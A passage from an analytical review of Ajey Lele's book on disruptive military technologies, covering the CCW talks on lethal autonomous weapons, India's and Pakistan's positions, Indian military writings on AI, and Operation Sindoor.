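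The works Lele cites in chapter 14 show that people have worried about these problems since at least the 1980s, although citing a work doesn't mean he agreed with it. One is a 1987 book called *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*. Another is "New technologies and the qualitative arms race", a working paper that India submitted to a UN special session on disarmament in 1988. A qualitative arms race is a competition for better weapons rather than more of them.

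Two other works on the list are about AI in very different senses. In a 2017 open letter, founders of robotics and AI companies warned that autonomous weapons could let wars move faster than people can comprehend. They asked governments to find a way to protect people from the dangers, though news reports often called the letter a demand for a ban. Carl Shulman's 2009 paper *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* is about a possible race to build machines that could design their own, more capable successors. Such machines would raise much larger problems than Harpy or Iron Dome.

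Lele's theory of innovation helps explain why control is difficult. If armed forces now adopt technology from the civilian market, governments cannot easily restrict it at the source. Sood makes this argument directly. Nuclear and space technology began as military programmes, and states agreed on some controls before civilian uses spread. But robotics and AI already have many civilian uses, and private companies own much of the technology. The Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, contained an Nvidia computer.

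Sood adds that Cold War arms control depended on rough parity between two superpowers that both wanted stability. A country with a clear lead has less reason to accept limits, and its rivals do not want a treaty that preserves the lead.

Verification may be harder still. Lele notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member demand a challenge inspection of another, but that no state had ever done so. He suspects that states feared a challenge in return. Autonomous weapons would add another problem, because a drone's software determines whether it waits for human approval before attacking, and its owner could change that software after the inspectors left. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the code only because the drone had crashed.

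### The talks in Geneva

When Lele wrote, governments were discussing LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. He thought the talks were at an early stage. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), chaired by the Indian diplomat Amandeep Gill, first met in November 2017. In 2023 the treaty's members asked the group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument, but left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

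The Netherlands, which chaired the group from 2024, developed a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. The 2025 versions included a ban on weapons that could not comply with IHL and a requirement for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 states willing to negotiate on this basis at the end of 2025 and 76, including 70 of the treaty's 128 members, by the close of the group's final session on 4 September 2026. The organisation campaigns for a treaty as part of Stop Killer Robots, but its count relies on public statements.

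Most states had backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, but they did not get those negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened at the treaty's review conference in Geneva that November. By the last night, the draft called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" but left its legal force open. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. At about half past three in the morning, "negotiate" became "elaborate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were removed.

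Løvold supports a treaty and blames the United States as well as Russia, though most of the specific objections he describes came from Russia. Other reports describe the same outcome. In The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), conference president Julien Thoni confirms that some countries rejected the word "negotiate". He expects the next two years of talks to determine which weapons IHL forbids and which it allows under regulation. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the rules could be legally binding or optional.

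The requirement for consensus probably matters more than the change of verb, because Russia or any other member could have blocked the final text even under a mandate to negotiate. The governance problem in Lele's abstract therefore does not depend on weapons entering service faster. The experts met for nine years without producing a binding rule, while armed forces continued to develop the weapons.

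### India and Pakistan

India's votes at the United Nations on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) have changed more than its reasons for them. In 2023, India was one of five countries that voted against a resolution on LAWS in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, while 164 voted in favour, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. India abstained in the committee the next year, and the full General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025, India voted in favour in the committee, where the result was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

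India explained its votes in 2024 and 2025 in much the same way. Both times it said that the GGE was addressing the full range of concerns comprehensively and inclusively. In 2025 it also thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that the CCW is the right forum for balancing "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". Apparently the resolution had moved closer to India's position, rather than India moving closer to supporting a ban. Keeping the subject in the CCW also gives India a veto over any new rules there.

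Noor, a Pakistani analyst, argued for regulation in 2023. She distinguishes between pessimists, who want a ban; optimists, who see military and even humanitarian benefits; and realists, who think it is too late for a ban but want controls. She puts India among the optimists because it opposes a pre-emptive ban, and Pakistan among the pessimists. Lele is closer to her realists. Noor wants governments to agree on definitions, and states developing LAWS to be more open about their programmes. She also wants campaigners to build public pressure, as they did against nuclear weapons, so that leaders would find it politically difficult to use LAWS without effective human control.

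Her doubts about the negotiating format have held up well, but her preferred precedent is not encouraging, because no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty and she accepts that the movement has achieved little disarmament. She is more persuasive about the incentives in South Asia, where she warns that Pakistan may drop its support for a ban and build LAWS itself if India continues to develop them "without consequences".

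The IDSA comment makes the same argument from the Indian side: major countries will continue their research whatever the United Nations adopts. It adds that LAWS are strategically important to an India facing a "two and a half front war", which usually means simultaneous conflict with Pakistan, China and insurgents at home. An agreement with Pakistan alone would therefore not remove India's reasons for wanting the weapons. India is also wary of regional arms control. The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026) reports that only those two countries opposed a resolution on it from Pakistan and Belarus, while 180 voted in favour.

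Løvold wants supporters of a treaty to pursue it outside the CCW so that a few countries cannot veto it. Campaigners and sympathetic governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997, after the CCW had produced only weaker restrictions, and a similar effort led to a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. Sood points out that the major military powers stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty. India and Pakistan have joined neither treaty.

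## How was the book received in India, and how have its claims fared?

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find, in India or elsewhere, though Lele's institute, booksellers and libraries list it. At least two later Indian papers cite it, but officers can use a survey like this without citing it, so citations are weak evidence of how much influence it has had.

One of the two is Rama Mohan and Tewari's 2024 paper on 3D printing. The other is Gopal's 2021 brief for the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies (CENJOWS), a military think tank in New Delhi, titled *Disruptive Defence Technology Kaleidoscope & a Way Ahead for Atmanirbhar Bharat*. Gopal cites the book once, where he writes that dual-use technologies require more discretion when armed forces turn them into weapons. "Atmanirbhar Bharat" is a government slogan meaning "self-reliant India".

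Gopal, a lieutenant colonel, covers much of the same ground as Lele and adds quantum technology, directed energy and exoskeletons, which are frames that help a soldier carry heavier loads. His definition of disruption isn't very consistent either. He writes that disruptive innovations change a technology so much that its original form perishes, but also that they cannot be considered a replacement for present-day technologies. However, he takes a useful test from *Game Changers*, the CNAS study that Lele also cites. Under this test, a technology changes the game only if the concept for using it, the purpose and the timing all fit. Aircraft carriers met this test in the 1960s or 1970s, but a small state that acquired one now would only cause concern. The test could have helped Lele choose among his eleven fields.

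Gopal is more specific about Indian institutions than Lele is in his articles. He complains that organisations duplicate each other's projects, and that development takes so long that the technology is outdated when it arrives. He wants state-owned defence companies to offer finished products instead of waiting for the forces to state their requirements, and points out that Apple does not ask what to include in an iPhone. The comparison is weak because Apple can sell to hundreds of millions of people, while an Indian missile maker depends mainly on the Indian forces.

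### The case for building autonomous weapons

Lele was one of many Indians writing on these subjects. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) says that government bodies, think tanks and officers in India began discussing machine intelligence in the 2010s. Two substantial papers came out in 2018, before the book, and neither cites Lele's earlier work.

Pant (2018), in *Future Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, makes a stronger case for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) than Lele does. Pant, then a serving air force group captain and a research fellow at Lele's institute, argues that keeping a human in the loop slows decisions, and that no country would want to lose expensive aircraft because its opponent's machines were faster. He cites a 2016 simulation in which a program called ALPHA beat a retired US Air Force colonel in repeated dogfights. He concludes that India should start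 acquiring and developing LAWS. Lele's article on the subject, published five months later, put more emphasis on norms.

Pant explains that a little noise in a photograph of a toothbrush can make software identify it as a baseball bat, and that smoke and dust could have similar effects in battle. He proposes sending drones into an area that contains only enemy troops and equipment. Since everything there would be a target, the drones could "press on" even when they could not identify an object with confidence. In counter-terrorist operations among civilians, they might have to abort.

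This depends on the area being free of civilians, and even then the law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, Ukraine's 2024 test of drones in "Terminator mode" followed almost the same plan. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was flying over a city, where Pant's assumption does not hold.

Pant's argument about cost resembles Lele's and has a similar weakness. He compares the hourly operating cost of an F-22 fighter, $68,362, with $3,679 for a Predator drone, but the Predator is a slow propeller aircraft that cannot do an F-22's job. He expects a jet-powered combat drone to cost up to half as much to operate as a manned fighter, which is a much smaller saving.

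He is better on India's weaknesses. He reports that in 2017 the country had about 29,000 AI professionals and 6 percent of the world's AI companies, most of them small. In February 2018 the government formed a 17-member task force on AI for defence under N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons. Pant noticed that its list of possible uses left out developing customised chips, although India designed many chips and manufactured almost none. That was a good criticism, since the United States later made advanced chips the main target of its controls on Chinese AI.

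### Plans for the Indian Army

*Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dash, 2018), a paper for the Centre for Land Warfare Studies (CLAWS) in New Delhi, focuses on how AI would connect to the army's existing equipment. It proposes a "3A" model that combines autonomy and AI with the army's strategy of area denial, which restricts an enemy's freedom to operate in an area. Drones and ground sensors would collect information, software would sort and analyse it, and commanders or autonomous weapons would respond. For example, a ground robot might respond to an attempt to infiltrate across the Line of Control, which divides Indian-administered from Pakistani-administered Kashmir.

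Dash names the networks that would carry the information, from small units up to army headquarters, and assigns drones to different levels. Heron and Searcher drones would serve corps, divisions and brigades, while the much smaller Netra would suit a squad. Some details were already doubtful. For example, Dash includes the Nishant drone in the army's fleet, although a note in the paper cites a report that the army had cancelled further orders.

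*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in the Indian Army* (Jadhav, 2021) gives the most detailed plan. Jadhav, a colonel who had commanded a parachute battalion, cites Dash but not Lele in his 75 notes. He wants the army to start with small software modules and combine them later. The main obstacle he describes is that much of the data is in Word documents, presentations and other files that offices don't share, and years of experience are lost when a staff officer moves on.

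Jadhav would train software on three decades of records from the Line of Control and from counter-terrorist operations to help predict what an enemy will do. These records are a sensible place to begin, but they mostly show where soldiers detected infiltrators, so the software could overlook routes where nobody was caught. He also expects AI to remove bias from officers' promotions, but it might entrench bias if it learned from past promotions.

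Jadhav is more cautious than Pant about weapons. He recommends semi-autonomous systems that find and analyse a target but leave the firing to a person. He also wants the army to include loitering munitions in its doctrine immediately, a lesson he draws from Azerbaijan's war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020.

### Institutions and doctrine

The defence ministry created two bodies for military AI in February 2019, a month after the hardback of Lele's book appeared. The defence minister chairs the Defence AI Council, which sets the direction, and the secretary for defence production chairs the Defence AI Project Agency, which is supposed to carry it out. Jadhav reports an annual allocation of one billion rupees (then about $14 million) to the three services. He calls the council and the agency "two loose committees", says little is known about their results, and describes the three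 services as working in "independent silos".

By comparison, Pant cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $7.4 billion on AI, big data and cloud computing in 2017. The figures cover different categories, but that alone can't easily explain such a large gap. In July 2022, the Indian ministry launched 75 AI products for defence. This was visible progress, but it does not show how many units use the products or whether they work in the field.

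Doctrine changed even more slowly. In *AI in the Indian Armed Services*, a CLAWS Journal article, Bommakanti (2021) found that the services' individual and joint doctrines had a limited view of AI or none, even though all three services were already using it in some form. Lele's theory allows for this delay because he puts adoption before doctrinal change, but it also implies that India would not get the full military advantage until its doctrine caught up.

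### Lele's position since 2019

In March 2023, Lele published an article on military AI in the magazine Defence & Security Alert. According to the summary in MP-IDSA's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he wrote that AI could become a "new nuclear power" and change the existing global order. This fits poorly with his argument that military technology now comes from the civilian market. A nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard and inspectors can measure, whereas much AI software is available to anyone. Nuclear weapons also deter partly because everyone knows roughly what they would do. A government would find it much harder to show how good its software is without revealing how to defeat it.

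*Algorithmic Warfare* (Lele, 2025) is more measured. Lele wrote this commentary in October 2025, a few days after defence minister Rajnath Singh urged Indian start-ups to develop AI, autonomous systems and other new weapons. He defines "algorithmic warfare" as the use of algorithms, mainly AI and machine learning, in military systems and tactics, and traces it back to the computers of the Second World War and the automated air defences of the 1960s. He also says that the progress from basic computers to quantum computers has been instrumental in transforming military operations. This is premature for quantum computers, since no armed force is known to have used one in combat.

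Lele's account of autonomy has changed since his 2019 article on LAWS. Most of his examples in that article were missile defences, and he expected full autonomy to be mainly defensive. He now gives drones, loitering munitions and cyber tools as examples of systems that can work with little or no human intervention. He also calls defensive interceptors "automated", which suits them better than the "fully autonomous" label he once gave to Aegis.

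He names algorithmic bias, adversarial manipulation and unintended escalation as risks without explaining them, but all three are plausible. Software trained mostly on images of deserts may make more mistakes in a forest. An enemy could deceive it with decoys or unusual paint. Pant had thought such attacks unlikely because military networks are isolated, but an enemy doesn't need network access to use decoys or paint. Escalation is a particular danger between India and Pakistan, because missiles could cross the border within minutes and leave little time to check a false warning.

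Lele's main recommendation is still that India invest "robustly" and build its own capabilities, because he considers the advantages "immense and undeniable". He does not adjust this advice for the risks, although they could have led him to recommend spending part of the money on testing. He is less direct about regulation than in 2019, when he called it "high time" for norms. In 2025 he reports that others want regulation and that the major powers prefer to "wait and see". He reports the arguments for and against human control without choosing between them.

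### Operation Sindoor

Lele says that Singh, in the speech that prompted the commentary, "clearly implied" that India had already used some of the new technologies successfully in Operation Sindoor. India launched the operation on 7 May 2025 with strikes on what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in April. A ceasefire followed on 10 May. The minister's list of technologies included drones, quantum computing and directed-energy weapons as well as AI, so his remark does not establish that AI was important in the operation.

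Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the fighting, was more specific that October. He said AI had helped the army assess threats and combine intelligence into a common picture. To judge how much it helped, outsiders would need records of what the software recommended and what commanders then did.

The evidence for drones and automation is better. India and Pakistan both used drones in large numbers, and Pakistan displayed the wreckage of Harops, Israeli loitering munitions that India had launched. The Harop is related to the Harpy but also has a camera that lets an operator choose a target or call off the attack, so its use does not prove that a weapon selected its own target.

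Indian officials also praised Akashteer, an air defence control and reporting system that combines radar data and helps units share out targets. It is one of the networks Dash named in 2018. In its 2023 contract, the ministry calls it "automated", but an automated system need not use machine learning.

The air battle is a better test of Lele's general theory. He writes in the book's published description that technological superiority "always" offers militaries an advantage. India lost aircraft on the first night, which its chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, later attributed to tactical mistakes. He said the air force corrected them and flew all its types of jet again two days later. India then struck Pakistani air bases with missiles including the BrahMos, which is supersonic but well below hypersonic speed. India had much the same equipment throughout the four days, so the change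 in tactics probably mattered more than any new technology. This supports Lele's argument about doctrine much more strongly than his claim that technological superiority always offers an advantage.

Organisational changes followed in July 2025, when the army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, announced new brigades that combine infantry, armour, artillery and drones, as well as drone platoons for infantry battalions. In Lele's terms, India was moving from adopting drones to changing how it would fight with them.

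### Does AI replace human judgement?

In *AI, Automation, and War*, British scholar Anthony King challenges common beliefs about autonomous warfare. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, he uses case studies, military doctrine and history to argue that armed forces use AI mainly to augment human judgement, not to replace it. The reviewer thinks the operational and technological data substantially support this argument.

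Sahni's account of Operation Sindoor fits King's argument well, because the software Sahni describes informed commanders. Most of the uses in Lele's chapter on AI, apart from LAWS, also fit it. King's argument conflicts more with Lele's expectation, in his 2022 article, that some machines could make battlefield decisions for people.

The Zaporizhzhia attack and the reported Ukrainian test support Lele's expectation. King can accept both as exceptions, but jamming and commercially available computers could quickly make such exceptions common.

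It can also be hard to tell whether software is supporting a person's judgement or replacing it, as when Ukrainian software marks a target before the pilot can see it. An army could check by recording how often its soldiers rejected the software's targets and how often they were right to reject them.
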